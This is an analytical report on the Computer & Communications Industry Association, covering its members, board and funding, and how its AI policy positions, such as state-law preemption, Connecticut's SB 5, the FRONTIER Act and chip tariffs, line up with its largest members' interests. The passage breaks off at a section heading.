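# The Computer &amp; Communications Industry Association: its members, its funding and whose interests it represents on AI

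## What CCIA is, which companies belong to it and who sits on its board

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is an American trade association, a non-profit that companies fund to promote their common business interests, mainly by lobbying. Its members include Amazon, Apple and Google, as well as much smaller firms in online retail, software and telecoms. Its main office is in Washington, and it has others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. CCIA's website lists artificial intelligence as one of fourteen policy areas, and in some press releases on the site the association speaks for the "tech industry" as a whole.

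Companies in that industry play different roles in AI. A few train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers). Others rent out the computing power for training and running those models (cloud providers), and many build AI into their own products or operations (deployers). A law that burdens one group can leave another unaffected or help it, so CCIA's position on an AI bill may represent the interests of only some of these companies.

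### History and activities

According to CCIA, seven chief executives of technology companies started the association in 1972 to lobby on technology and competition policy. Its early opponents were the dominant companies of the time. In 1973–74 it won access to records in the Justice Department's antitrust case against IBM and submitted a paper on IBM's conduct in the mainframe market. It took a leading part in the federal inquiry that made telephone carriers open their networks to computer services, and its timeline lists the 1982 breakup of AT&T as a gain for the industry. It also worked with regulators before a judge ruled in 1999 that Microsoft had abused its monopoly in PC operating systems.

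In October 2023 CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2023) filed a brief backing Amazon against the Federal Trade Commission, in a consumer-protection suit over how the company enrolled customers in Prime and handled cancellations. NetChoice is a trade association of online businesses that often goes to court alongside CCIA. In the brief, CCIA described itself as a promoter of "open markets, open systems, and open networks". It applies the same motto to its work against IBM, so the motto is a poor guide to whether CCIA will oppose a large company or defend it.

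Besides lobbying, CCIA runs a litigation center, a research center, a center for policy in the US states and another for space and radio spectrum. The research center publishes economic studies that support the lobbying. Its 2026 study of generative AI drew on eight surveys of more than 18,000 Americans and found that three in four adults had used the technology. The Brussels office, CCIA Europe, lobbies EU institutions and sometimes national governments. It entered Ireland's register of lobbyists in May 2026, according to Lobbying.ie's *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* (2026).

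CCIA's lawsuits also force it to disclose some of its members. A US association can challenge a law on its members' behalf if at least one member could have sued on its own, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. CCIA therefore has to tell the court which of its members a law affects. CCIA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed that February, challenges a Utah law that makes app stores check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. It names Google, Amazon and Apple as members that run app stores. CCIA is also fighting a similar law in Texas, which a federal judge blocked in December 2025. An appeals court let the Texas law take effect in June 2026, and CCIA then asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

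### Three tests of whom an association represents

CCIA promises on its website to promote "the collective interests of their industries and their consumers", meaning its members' industries and customers. In the Utah complaint, it said its mission was to promote open markets and advocate for "the interests of the world's leading providers of technology products and ...". The second description is narrower and probably more candid, but neither explains whose interests CCIA represents when the leading providers want different things.

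Three tests give a better answer:

1. Who belongs to the association, and who governs it?
2. Who pays for it?
3. Whose stakes do its positions serve? That is, which companies would gain or lose money from the laws it supports and opposes?

CCIA's members, its funders and the companies that benefit from its positions can be different. A company can belong for years and pay little, or pay for a single campaign and take no interest in the rest of CCIA's work. A company that has never joined can also benefit from a position CCIA took for its members. This is a serious possibility in AI, where several of the most important developers are outside the association. The rest of this section covers membership.

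CCIA is a non-profit corporation under Virginia law, tax-exempt as a business league, the category that also covers chambers of commerce. It issues no shares, and its lawyers reported no parent company in CCIA's *Application to Vacate Stay Pending Appeal* (2026), the Supreme Court filing in the Texas case. So no firm can own CCIA, and a company that wants to influence it has to do so through membership, money, a board seat or persuasion.

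### The members

CCIA lists its members on its website, but the most recent full list given under oath dates from July 2024. CCIA's president submitted it to a federal court in a challenge to a Texas law on minors' use of online services. *Declaration of Matthew Schruers in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Schruers, 2024) lists 24 companies. The table sorts them by their main role in AI.

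| Main role in AI | Members in July 2024 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Google, Meta | 2 |
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Cloudflare | 2 |
| Chipmakers | Intel, TSMC | 2 |
| Deployers | Apple, Coupang, Deliveroo, eBay, Intuit, Nord Security, Opera, Pinterest, Rakuten, Red Hat, Shopify, Uber, Viagogo, Waymo, X, Zebra | 16 |
| Telecom and other | Dish Network, Texas.net | 2 |

The sorting takes some judgment. Google is a large cloud provider as well as a frontier developer. Amazon trains its own models, so one could move it up a row. Apple also trains models, mainly for its own devices. "Deployer" is a loose label for a ticket reseller like Viagogo. Some entries are less independent than they look. Waymo, the driverless-car company, shares a parent company with Google, and Red Hat has belonged since 2019 to IBM, CCIA's first major opponent.

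Still, two thirds of the members are deployers, and if each member had an equal say, CCIA would mostly represent AI's customers. But members such as Deliveroo and Google differ greatly in size and in what they have at stake in AI law, which a head count doesn't reflect.

The membership also turns over fairly quickly. *Declaration of CCIA in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Schruers, 2021), filed in an earlier case, listed 28 companies. Seventeen were still listed in 2024, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Intel and Meta (called Facebook in 2021). Eleven had left, including Samsung, Mozilla, Stripe, Yahoo and the British telecom company BT. Seven had joined, of which the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC matters most for AI. Because the big American platforms stayed while the firms around them changed, the 2024 list is a better guide to which platforms belong than to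 who the other members are.

There is newer evidence for several of the larger members. The Utah complaint confirms that Amazon, Apple and Google were members as of February 2026, and ACT (2026), a trade association for small app developers, described the same three as CCIA members in a Supreme Court brief that June. Cloudflare lists CCIA among the associations it belongs to. EchoStar, Dish Network's parent company, has a representative on CCIA's board.

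Meta is very likely still a member, though the recent evidence is thinner than for Amazon, Apple and Google. Schruers named it twice in the 2024 declaration, once in the full list of members and once as the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which the Texas law covered. A year later, NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) sought protection for sites that "Plaintiffs' members" run, including Facebook and Instagram. That is weak evidence, because Meta also belongs to NetChoice and the complaint does not separate the two memberships. In February 2026, Deseret News (2026), reporting on the Utah suit, gave CCIA's members as "Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta". In its complaint in that suit, CCIA singled out only the first three as members that the law burdens, but it chose them because they run app stores, and it added that "numerous other" members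 make apps.

### AI developers outside the association

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI were not on CCIA's 2021 member list and were not members in July 2024. Whether any of them has joined since is unconfirmed.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the least clear case. In March 2025 it bought the social network X, which was a CCIA member in 2024. If X is still a member, xAI is connected to CCIA through its subsidiary. The 2025 complaint covers X's site, but it leaves X's membership uncertain because of the same ambiguity as for Meta.

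The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia leaves large gaps in CCIA's member list. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known companies whose main business is frontier models, and Nvidia designs most of the chips those models run on. The two frontier developers on the list, Google and Meta, both make most of their money from advertising. CCIA does comment on matters affecting non-members. In September 2026, after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", CCIA published a statement of the tech industry's concern, but this isn't evidence that Anthropic has joined.

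### The board

CCIA's web page *Board of Directors & Executives* listed nine names in 2026. Readers can compare them with the names in CCIA's Form 990s, the public returns that US non-profits file each year with the tax authority. ProPublica's *Computer And Communications Industry Association* collects these returns, which name directors but not their employers.

| On the 2026 page | Employer given | In the returns for 2019–2023 |
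|---|---|---|
| Edward Black, chairman | CCIA (chief executive emeritus) | Chief executive in 2019, chairman from 2020 |
| Daniel O'Connor, vice chairman | Amazon | Director from 2020 |
| Jennifer Kuhn | Apple | Absent |
| Rachel Wolbers | Google | Absent |
| Jeff Blum | EchoStar | Director in every year but 2020 |
| Bernie McKay | None given | Director in every year but 2020 |
| Tom Rabon | None given | Director in every year |
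| Matt Schruers, president | CCIA | Vice president in 2019, president from 2020 |
| Daniel Johnson, secretary and treasurer | CCIA | General counsel in every year |

Apart from Black, Schruers and Johnson, the board has six people, three of whom work for Amazon, Apple and Google. Those companies made up an eighth of the 2024 member list but hold half of these six seats. The page identifies nobody from Meta or either chipmaker. Of the sixteen deployers in the earlier table, only Apple certainly has someone on the board, though McKay or Rabon may represent another. This suggests that the largest members have more influence than their share of the membership would imply, and it is the best evidence of this in the membership records.

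It is harder to say whether their weight has grown. Four people listed in the 2023 return had left the board by 2026: Bruce Aitken, then vice chairman, and the directors Lauren Culbertson, AJ Bhadelia and Jennifer Taylor Hodges. The two newcomers come from Apple and Google, but either company may have just replaced one representative with another. Blum, McKay and Rabon were already directors in 2015. That year's return, on ProPublica, also lists a Daniel H. O'Connor as CCIA's senior director of public policy, with a salary of $147,285. He is very likely the O'Connor who now works for Amazon and serves as CCIA's vice chairman.

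A board seat doesn't amount to control, however. In September 2026, CCIA's page still listed the same nine people, with names, titles and some employers, but gave no information about voting rights, membership tiers or how a company gets a seat. The heading covers executives as well as directors, so some of the nine may not have a vote. If large members pay for a higher tier with more votes, the count of 24 companies would be a poor guide to influence. The three seats would matter less than they seem to if every member has one vote and the board only supervises the budget. The board does choose the president, since CCIA says the board promoted Schruers to the post in 2019. It is unclear whether the board also approves positions on AI bills or leaves them to Schruers's staff and whichever members care most.

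## What tax returns and lobbying disclosures show about who pays

Companies that belong to a US trade association pay dues, which fund whatever the association decides to do. Some also make special contributions, which usually fund a single campaign and let a company pay for the work it cares about most. Conference sponsorships and investments bring in a little more.

CCIA reports its income by type on its Form 990, but the public can't see who paid. The form has a schedule for large contributors, but the IRS removes their names before it releases a business league's return. Since 2020, business leagues have only had to keep those names on file, not send them to the IRS. Civic Intelligence's *Computer and Communications Industry*, a page built from IRS data, reproduces much of CCIA's latest return, which covers 2024. CCIA's staff prepared that return, and CCIA reported that no independent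 accountant had audited its accounts.

### Dues and contributions

On Form 990, dues go under "program services" if members get benefits of about the same value in return, and under "contributions" if they are closer to a gift. CCIA puts them under program services. In 2015 it labelled all $1.4 million of its program service revenue as membership dues and reported $4.9 million in contributions separately, according to Civic Intelligence's copy of the return. For 2022 Give Freely, a charity guide that takes its figures from ProPublica, splits the $3.7 million of program service revenue into $3,629,443 in dues and $102,493 in sponsorships. Give Freely's text is a rough summary, but the two amounts add up to ProPublica's total. In 2024 CCIA reported no dues under contributions, so its dues that year were probably no more than its $3.8 million in program service revenue.

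The table combines ProPublica's figures for 2020–2023 with Civic Intelligence's for 2024. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions | Program services (mostly dues) | Total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 2021 | 13.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| 2022 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 3.7 | 83.2 |
| 2023 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 3.3 | 18.1 |
| 2024 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 3.8 | 24.4 |

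Dues pay for a small part of what CCIA does. In 2024, contributions made up 81% of its revenue and program services 16%. CCIA has long relied on contributions, which were 78% of revenue in 2010, but the amounts used to be much smaller.

If the 24 companies on the July 2024 member list had split that year's dues equally, each would have paid at most about $158,000. Trade associations often scale dues to company size, so Google may well pay far more than Texas.net. On its 2024 return, CCIA reported a single class of membership, whose representatives elect the directors, so a paid tier with extra votes is unlikely, though members can still pay different fees.

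Most of the contributions are probably special contributions from a fairly small number of companies. CCIA reported no government grants and no fundraising spending in 2024, so the $19.4 million it raised probably came from companies it already knew. Some donors restrict their money, normally to a particular purpose or period. CCIA held $1.5 million in restricted funds at the start of 2024 and $0.4 million at the end. It also held $19.9 million in deferred revenue, which is money committed in advance. That is about five times a year's dues, so most of it is likely to be contributions for later work.

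The first activity CCIA described in its tax return for 2015 was a series of events about tax filing, with eight in California to help taxpayers and thirty nationwide to promote Free File, a scheme in which private firms offer free tax software. Few technology companies have a stake in tax filing. Intuit, which makes TurboTax and was on CCIA's 2024 member list, is an exception, but the return doesn't identify who paid for the events.

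### The 2022 antitrust campaign

CCIA's revenue rose more than sixfold in 2022, then fell most of the way back in 2023. Almost all of the rise came from contributions, which totaled $80.0 million, about $67.6 million above the average for 2021 and 2023. Program service revenue hardly changed. CCIA spent nearly all of the money within the year. Little of it can have been prepaid before 2022, because CCIA's total liabilities, which include any money paid in advance, were only $14.3 million at the end of 2021.

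The most likely reason for the rise is CCIA's campaign against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. This antitrust bill would have restricted how the largest platforms, mainly Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, could favor their own products over competitors'. CCIA ran advertisements against it under the slogan "Don't Break What Works". In one, it warned that the bill "could break Amazon's guaranteed two-day delivery", according to *History repeats itself with Big Tech's misleading advertising*, a critical Brookings commentary from mid-2022. Brookings takes donations from all four companies. The bill never reached a Senate floor vote.

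Estimates of CCIA's advertising come from the middle of the campaign:

- Walsh (2022), in *Internet Regulation*, an analysis for the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, put CCIA's share at over $22 million of a $43.8 million purchase by opponents of the bill. The advertisements started on May 26, 2022 and were due to run until at least July 11, in nearly 40 states.
- The Wall Street Journal gave "more than $23 million" for CCIA, the most of any group, in a mid-2022 story excerpted in NetChoice's *Big Tech Has Spent $36 Million on Ads to Torpedo Antitrust Bill*. In the same story Schruers called the campaign one of CCIA's most significant in recent years.
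- Brookings, citing the Journal, gave over $24 million of the $36 million total. The Journal had presumably updated its story.

These estimates overlap, so adding them would count the same advertisements more than once. The advertising they cover accounts for only about a third of the extra contributions, leaving roughly $45 million unexplained. Some of that probably paid for more advertising against the bill later in the year. Give Freely's paraphrase of CCIA's 2022 return also lists public relations, "citizen education", an economic analysis and a full-day event among the group's work against the bill.

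CCIA also spent some of the money opposing a different bill. In December it announced television and online advertisements against the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would have let news publishers bargain jointly with large platforms (CCIA, 2022). ProPublica's summary of the return has no line for advertising, so it is unclear how much went to each campaign. *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress' most aggressive oversight* (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022) combines lobbying since 2021 by the four companies and all their trade groups, so it doesn't show how much CCIA spent.

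The summary figures don't list who supplied the extra $67.6 million, but the four targeted companies are by far the most likely contributors. They had the most to lose and could easily afford it. A member like Opera or Zebra had little reason to give millions to stop a bill that wouldn't have applied to it, and smaller members that depend on the big platforms might have gained from the bill. The four may have shared the cost very unevenly, though. Meta was also funding its own group against antitrust legislation, the American Edge Project, so it may have given CCIA less than its size would suggest. A company outside the membership could also have contributed.

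If this inference is right, CCIA's largest members can multiply its budget within a year when a law threatens them, and members with other priorities cannot do the same. This is stronger evidence of unequal influence than the board seats in the previous section, although it concerns antitrust rather than AI.

Contributions have also stayed high since the campaign. They totaled $19.4 million in 2024, almost double the 2021 figure and more than five times the 2020 figure.

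### Members' own disclosures

Members' own disclosures could narrow down who pays. US companies don't have to publish their payments to trade associations, but many large ones voluntarily list the associations they belong to, as Cloudflare does with CCIA, and some give the amounts they pay or a range.

The amounts companies disclose can understate what they pay. Companies can't take a tax deduction for the part of their dues that an association spends on lobbying, so associations tell members how much that is, and some companies disclose only that part. In 2015, CCIA's notices to members listed $412,868 of $1.4 million in dues, or 30%, as nondeductible, according to Civic Intelligence. A member that disclosed only its nondeductible dues for that year would have left out the other 70%, and possibly a special contribution as well.

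How much Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Intel or Intuit pays CCIA is unconfirmed. So is whether CCIA publishes a dues schedule.

### Lobbying spending in Washington and Brussels

Lobbying disclosures show how an association spends its money and which laws it tries to influence, but little about where the money came from. According to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Computer & Communications Industry Association*, lobbyists hired by CCIA, including former Florida congressman Kendrick Meek, listed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and three related antitrust bills in their filings. The filings don't show which members' payments funded this work.

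In 2024, CCIA paid outside lobbyists $905,000, according to its tax return. That figure excludes lobbying by its own staff, which CCIA has to count in its quarterly reports to Congress. Its political action committee, which can give money to candidates, raised about $10,400 and spent $12,000 in 2025, according to the Federal Election Commission's *FEC Form 3X* (2026).

The largest members spend far more on lobbying under their own names. Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $5.3 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Each total is more than five times what CCIA paid outside lobbyists in all of 2024, though the companies' totals also include their own staff. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which were outside CCIA in 2024,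 spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million on lobbying in the same quarter.

Google and Meta don't need CCIA to get a meeting in Congress. They may value it more for advertisements, studies and lawsuits that carry an industry's name instead of their own. This fits CCIA's 2024 spending, which included $7.3 million on advertising, $2.5 million on outside lawyers, $1.5 million on policy studies and $1.2 million on public relations and communications consultants. It spent more on each of these than on outside lobbyists. But a smaller member that couldn't afford a Washington office might get a lot of lobbying for its dues, so these figures don't show that CCIA works only for its largest members.

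CCIA's European work has grown too. It reported spending $4.0 million in Europe in 2024, up from $1.1 million in 2015, and grew from one office and four employees there to two offices and ten employees. The spending totals include research and events as well as lobbying. The EU's Transparency Register uses a narrower measure, what organizations spend on lobbying EU institutions. LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, which republishes Register data, lists spending of €400,000–499,999 for 2018 and four full-time lobbyists.

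That is too old to describe CCIA Europe's lobbying on AI, and its current Register figure is unconfirmed. It may well be higher, since digital companies and their associations have increased their declared spending from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million a year, according to an analysis by two campaign groups that The Brussels Times reported. In a more recent disclosure on Ireland's register, Lobbying.ie, CCIA Europe reported a meeting with a member of the Irish parliament about the EU's AI rules, but that register doesn't cover spending.

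### AI in the accounts

On its 2024 return, CCIA described work on AI in the US, the EU and the UK but didn't say how much it spent on any of it. Business leagues, unlike charities, don't have to break down their spending by program. One of the few items with a clear link to AI is CCIA's $35,000 sponsorship of a New York event held by the Common Crawl Foundation, a non-profit whose archive of web pages developers use to train language models. CCIA also gave $150,000 to George Mason University's foundation for "educating policymakers" and preserving American leadership in technology, which may or may not include work on AI.

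Contributions have grown since 2021 alongside AI legislation, but the increase may have had other causes. Over the same years, CCIA was also fighting a children's online safety bill in Congress and proposals in Europe to make large websites pay telecom companies for network use, and contributors could have been paying for either effort. Even a list of contributors wouldn't show who paid for the work on AI, because Google could give millions for a campaign on app stores while every member's dues paid for the staff who work on AI. Tying a payment to an AI position would take more specific evidence, such as an invoice or a company's own statement of what its contribution was for.

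## How CCIA's AI positions compare with what its largest members sell

CCIA's accounts don't link any payment to an AI position, so the next best evidence is who would profit from the positions themselves.

### What the largest members have at stake

Google, Meta and Amazon all train AI models, but they make money from them in different ways. Google sells access to its Gemini models and builds them into its search and office software. Meta uses its models mainly in its social networks and advertising. Amazon has its own Nova models but earns far more from renting out computing power. In 2025 Amazon's cloud division had revenue of about $129 billion and Google's had about $59 billion.

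All three spend heavily on data centers. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Google's parent, Alphabet, forecast $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Some of Amazon's money goes to warehouses, but AI was the main reason planned spending rose at each company. A rule that raised these costs by 1% would cost the three about $5 billion a year, roughly 200 times CCIA's revenue in 2024.

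Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, which was not a CCIA member in 2024. Amazon had committed $8 billion to it by the end of 2024 and Google had invested about $3 billion by early 2025, and both amounts have probably grown. Anthropic also rents computing power from both companies. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Amazon and Google therefore lose money if a law slows Anthropic's growth, even though its models compete with theirs.

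### Preemption of state AI laws

CCIA's main request on AI in Washington is preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject. Support for it has been hard to win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

In October 2025, CCIA told the White House that existing law could cover most aspects of AI and that the 200 state AI bills passed so far could create a problematic patchwork (CCIA, 2025). In January 2026 it signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter in which more than 40 groups, most of them free-market campaigners and think tanks, asked Congress to temporarily preempt "certain" state AI laws while it worked on a national framework.

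The White House published its own framework in March, seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". In response, CCIA (2026) asked Congress for "appropriately tailored" rules and warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenge, but it didn't mention preemption.

The public-interest argument in the January letter is mostly about small firms. According to the letter, large companies may be able to absorb the cost of complying with many different state laws, but startups can't, so consumers end up with higher prices and fewer choices. The letter also appeals to national security and competition with other countries.

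Smaller CCIA members could well gain from broad preemption. A company like Shopify or Intuit, which sells software in every state, would have fewer rules to check. The largest members would save more in total, because they have more products and face more lawsuits. But if the letter is right about small firms, a patchwork of state laws also gives Google and Amazon an advantage over smaller rivals that preemption would remove. So the small-firm argument is more than a cover for the largest members' interests, at least for laws that apply to companies of every size, though many AI laws don't apply that broadly.

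### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's most widely reported argument for preemption is that it would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. The figure comes from *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), a CCIA paper by the association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener. Six months earlier, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), also published by CCIA, had put the saving at up to $269 billion.

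Both estimates combine savings on government contracts with extra tax revenue from a larger economy. The contracts would cost less because consultants and other contractors would use more AI and pass on the savings.

| Step in the calculation | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI adoption by contractors due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
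| Savings on $1.3 trillion of contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Share of GDP collected in federal taxes | 17% | 17.3% |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled because Wagener changed how he estimated growth. In May he added the same $120 billion to GDP every year. In November he used a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The extra GDP in his November estimate grows each year, reaching $659 billion in 2035.

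Penn Wharton was forecasting AI's whole effect on the economy, but Wagener credits all of it to preemption. His table compares a baseline with no AI gain to "GDP With Federal Preemption", which includes the full 1.5%. This amounts to assuming that AI would add nothing to GDP by 2035 if states kept their laws. Wagener doesn't seem to believe this himself, since he writes that without preemption adoption "would likely slow significantly".

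He is more cautious about contractors, assuming that preemption raises adoption by 20% and counting only the gain from that increase. If preemption were likewise responsible for a fifth of the GDP gain, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. The 20% is an assumption, so $151 billion isn't a reliable estimate either, but it shows how much of the $600 billion depends on the share of the GDP gain he credits to preemption.

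Wagener calls his estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast was the lowest of the four he considered. A low forecast of AI's total effect doesn't make the estimate conservative if preemption causes only a small part of that effect. The estimate also leaves out any harm that state laws prevent.

CCIA's savings estimate has drawn little independent criticism. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. S&P Global (2025) and the business news site CFO Dive reported the number alongside opponents of preemption, who attacked the policy rather than the calculation. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, for example, called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech".

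Even the number of state AI laws is uncertain. Wagener counted 131 enacted in 2025, using data updated that July, while CCIA had put the number at 200 in October. CFO Dive cited a count of just over 70 from the Transparency Coalition, a group that favors regulation. These counts probably use different definitions of an AI law, and none shows how many laws conflict.

### Connecticut's SB 5

While Congress debated preemption, CCIA opposed individual state bills, including Connecticut's SB 5, one of the broadest of 2026. In written comments to state legislators that March, CCIA (2026) argued that the bill's vague definitions could cover ordinary customer service chatbots and that the cost of monitoring users' conversations would keep smaller firms out of the market. It also warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment" and repeated the phrase in a May 7 letter asking Governor Ned Lamont to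 veto the bill, but he signed it.

The final law is a bundle of narrower rules, according to FPF's *SB 5 in Five*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. They affect CCIA's members very differently:

- **Companion chatbots.** Operators must have safety procedures for users who mention suicide or self-harm, with extra protections for minors. The law exempts many narrow, task-specific tools.
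- **Hiring and firing.** Employers must tell applicants and staff when software plays a substantial part in a decision about them. They don't have to audit it for bias.
- **Social media.** Platforms need a parent's consent before showing minors personalized recommendations.
- **Labeling AI content.** AI services with more than a million monthly users must attach data showing that AI made or altered the content.
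- **Frontier developers.** They can't punish employees who report catastrophic risks, and the large ones must set up an anonymous reporting process.

Google and Meta are exposed to most of these rules. Pinterest and X have reason to care about the social media rules, and any member that uses hiring software in Connecticut has to send notices. But a company like eBay has much less to lose than Meta. The labeling rule exempts small services. According to a Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the threshold for a large frontier developer was $500 million in annual revenue.

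CCIA's concern for smaller firms was more convincing in March than in May. The March text required an hourly reminder that the user was talking to a machine, for example, while the final law requires one every three hours for adults. The exemption for task-specific tools also addresses much of the complaint about customer service chatbots. CCIA still wanted the whole bill vetoed, which is consistent with protecting its largest members but also with a general objection to state-by-state rules.

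### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would subject developers to federal oversight and, in return, take away some of the states' power to regulate them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It sets two thresholds for their developers, both measured over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also undergo continuing assessments by a licensed outside organization.

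In return, the original bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect consumers and minors, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

This preemption is much narrower than the one in the January letter, and it would help different companies. Google and Meta would probably count as very large developers, and so would Amazon if it has trained a model above the threshold. They would get one set of safety rules instead of several. Deliveroo or Zebra would gain almost nothing, because state laws on chatbots and hiring software could stay in force. OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit more than most of CCIA's members would.

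In November Trahan announced a switch to floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. That removes much of the benefit for the largest developers, because they would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state ones. Illinois, for instance, passed a bill in 2026 requiring independent audits of some large frontier developers.

CCIA's position on the bill is unconfirmed. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA was not among the nine organizations Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July. TechNet, another technology trade association, said when the bill was introduced that the country needs a federal framework for evaluating AI's national security risks. The clearest recent hint of CCIA's position came on December 1, twelve days after Trahan's announcement, in a press release on its latest review of state laws. *CCIA Report Illustrates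 Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) quotes CCIA's state policy director calling for "a consistent national approach". A federal floor wouldn't provide that consistency, so CCIA probably still wants a federal ceiling.

### The EU's AI Act and cloud law

In June 2025 CCIA Europe asked EU leaders to pause the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Rules for developers of general-purpose models were due to apply that August, and CCIA Europe argued that important guidance was still missing. The complaint was reasonable, because the official code of practice for those developers was already late.

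The pause would have helped Google, Meta and Amazon first. But the Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, which matter more to deployers. The August rules took effect on schedule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules instead, which would help deployers more than frontier developers. CCIA Europe has continued to lobby on the EU's AI rules, including in the Irish meeting it disclosed, but the changes it now wants are unconfirmed.

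The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act matters more to Amazon and Google as cloud providers. One of its aims is to get more data centers built in Europe. Many European politicians also want the EU to depend less on American cloud companies, for instance by favoring European suppliers in public contracts.

CCIA Europe responded in October 2026 with a position paper, *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work*, subtitled "Expanding capacity, preserving choice". "Choice" very likely means letting customers keep buying from American providers. Amazon and Google would gain most from that. European businesses and public bodies that prefer American services would also gain, as would deployers if it kept prices down.

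CCIA's July 2024 member list includes no large European cloud provider, so there was probably nobody inside the association to argue for a European preference. In this case, the membership alone could explain CCIA's position, regardless of which members paid the most.

### Chip tariffs

In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on advanced computing chips but exempted those for US data centers. CCIA wants to keep that exemption and prevent a wider tariff that would also cover servers. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (Wagener, June 2026) estimates the cost to the US if the exemption ends and the wider tariff takes effect.

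Wagener calculates that the tariff amounts to a 15.6% tax on building a data center. He multiplies the share of data center spending that goes on computing equipment (78%) by the share of that equipment the US imports (80%) and the tariff rate (25%). He expects the tax to cancel, delay or move abroad about 20% of the construction planned for 2026–2030, or $450 billion.

Wagener's 15.6% figure is fairly solid if the tariff covers everything he assumes, but his estimate of the effect on the economy is much less solid. He treats each dollar of lost construction as a dollar of lost GDP, but GDP measures what a country produces, so imported equipment doesn't add to it. By his figures, about 62% of the spending goes to imports. Excluding them would cut the direct loss from $90 billion a year to about $34 billion, although there could be further losses if businesses had less computing power.

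Wagener also claims in his summary that data center construction made up 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, but further down he attributes the 92% to all information processing equipment and software, a much broader category.

Amazon, Google and Meta would gain most from keeping the exemption, because they are building the most. Smaller members, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, would gain indirectly if cloud prices stayed lower. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, also has an obvious interest in keeping it. Intel's interest is less clear, since a tariff could make its American factories more competitive. CCIA's public case is about growth and the 243,000 jobs it says are at risk. It opposes "premature" tariffs while the US builds up its own chip production, which leaves room for tariffs later.

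### AI bills CCIA has supported

CCIA's record is mostly what we would expect if it served only its largest members' profits, in that it rarely supports AI bills that would cost them money.

In March 2026 CCIA (2026) backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill to promote research, AI standards and cooperation between government and industry. This shows that CCIA doesn't oppose every AI bill, but this one gives AI companies a part in writing standards, so they would give up little under it.

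That September, CCIA led a group of organizations in asking California's governor to sign AB 1766, a bill about what schools teach. Legilist, a site that tracks bills, gives its title as "Health curriculum framework: human trafficking and online safety", and CCIA filed the letter under online safety, not AI.

In New Hampshire, CCIA opposed a chatbot bill because it let individuals sue companies, then worked with legislators to remove that provision, according to CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The compromise removed the part of the bill likely to cost CCIA's members most. The report's list of CCIA's work on state AI bills records support only for these amendments. CCIA also welcomed state task forces to study AI, which impose no duties on companies.

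CCIA's general view of liability in that report is more balanced. CCIA argues that developers and deployers shouldn't be liable when a user does harm, but also that users shouldn't be responsible for flaws a developer deliberately built into a model. But CCIA also objected that California's SB 53 focused on large developers, a complaint that is hard to explain as an attempt to help small ones.

### Why a match doesn't prove influence

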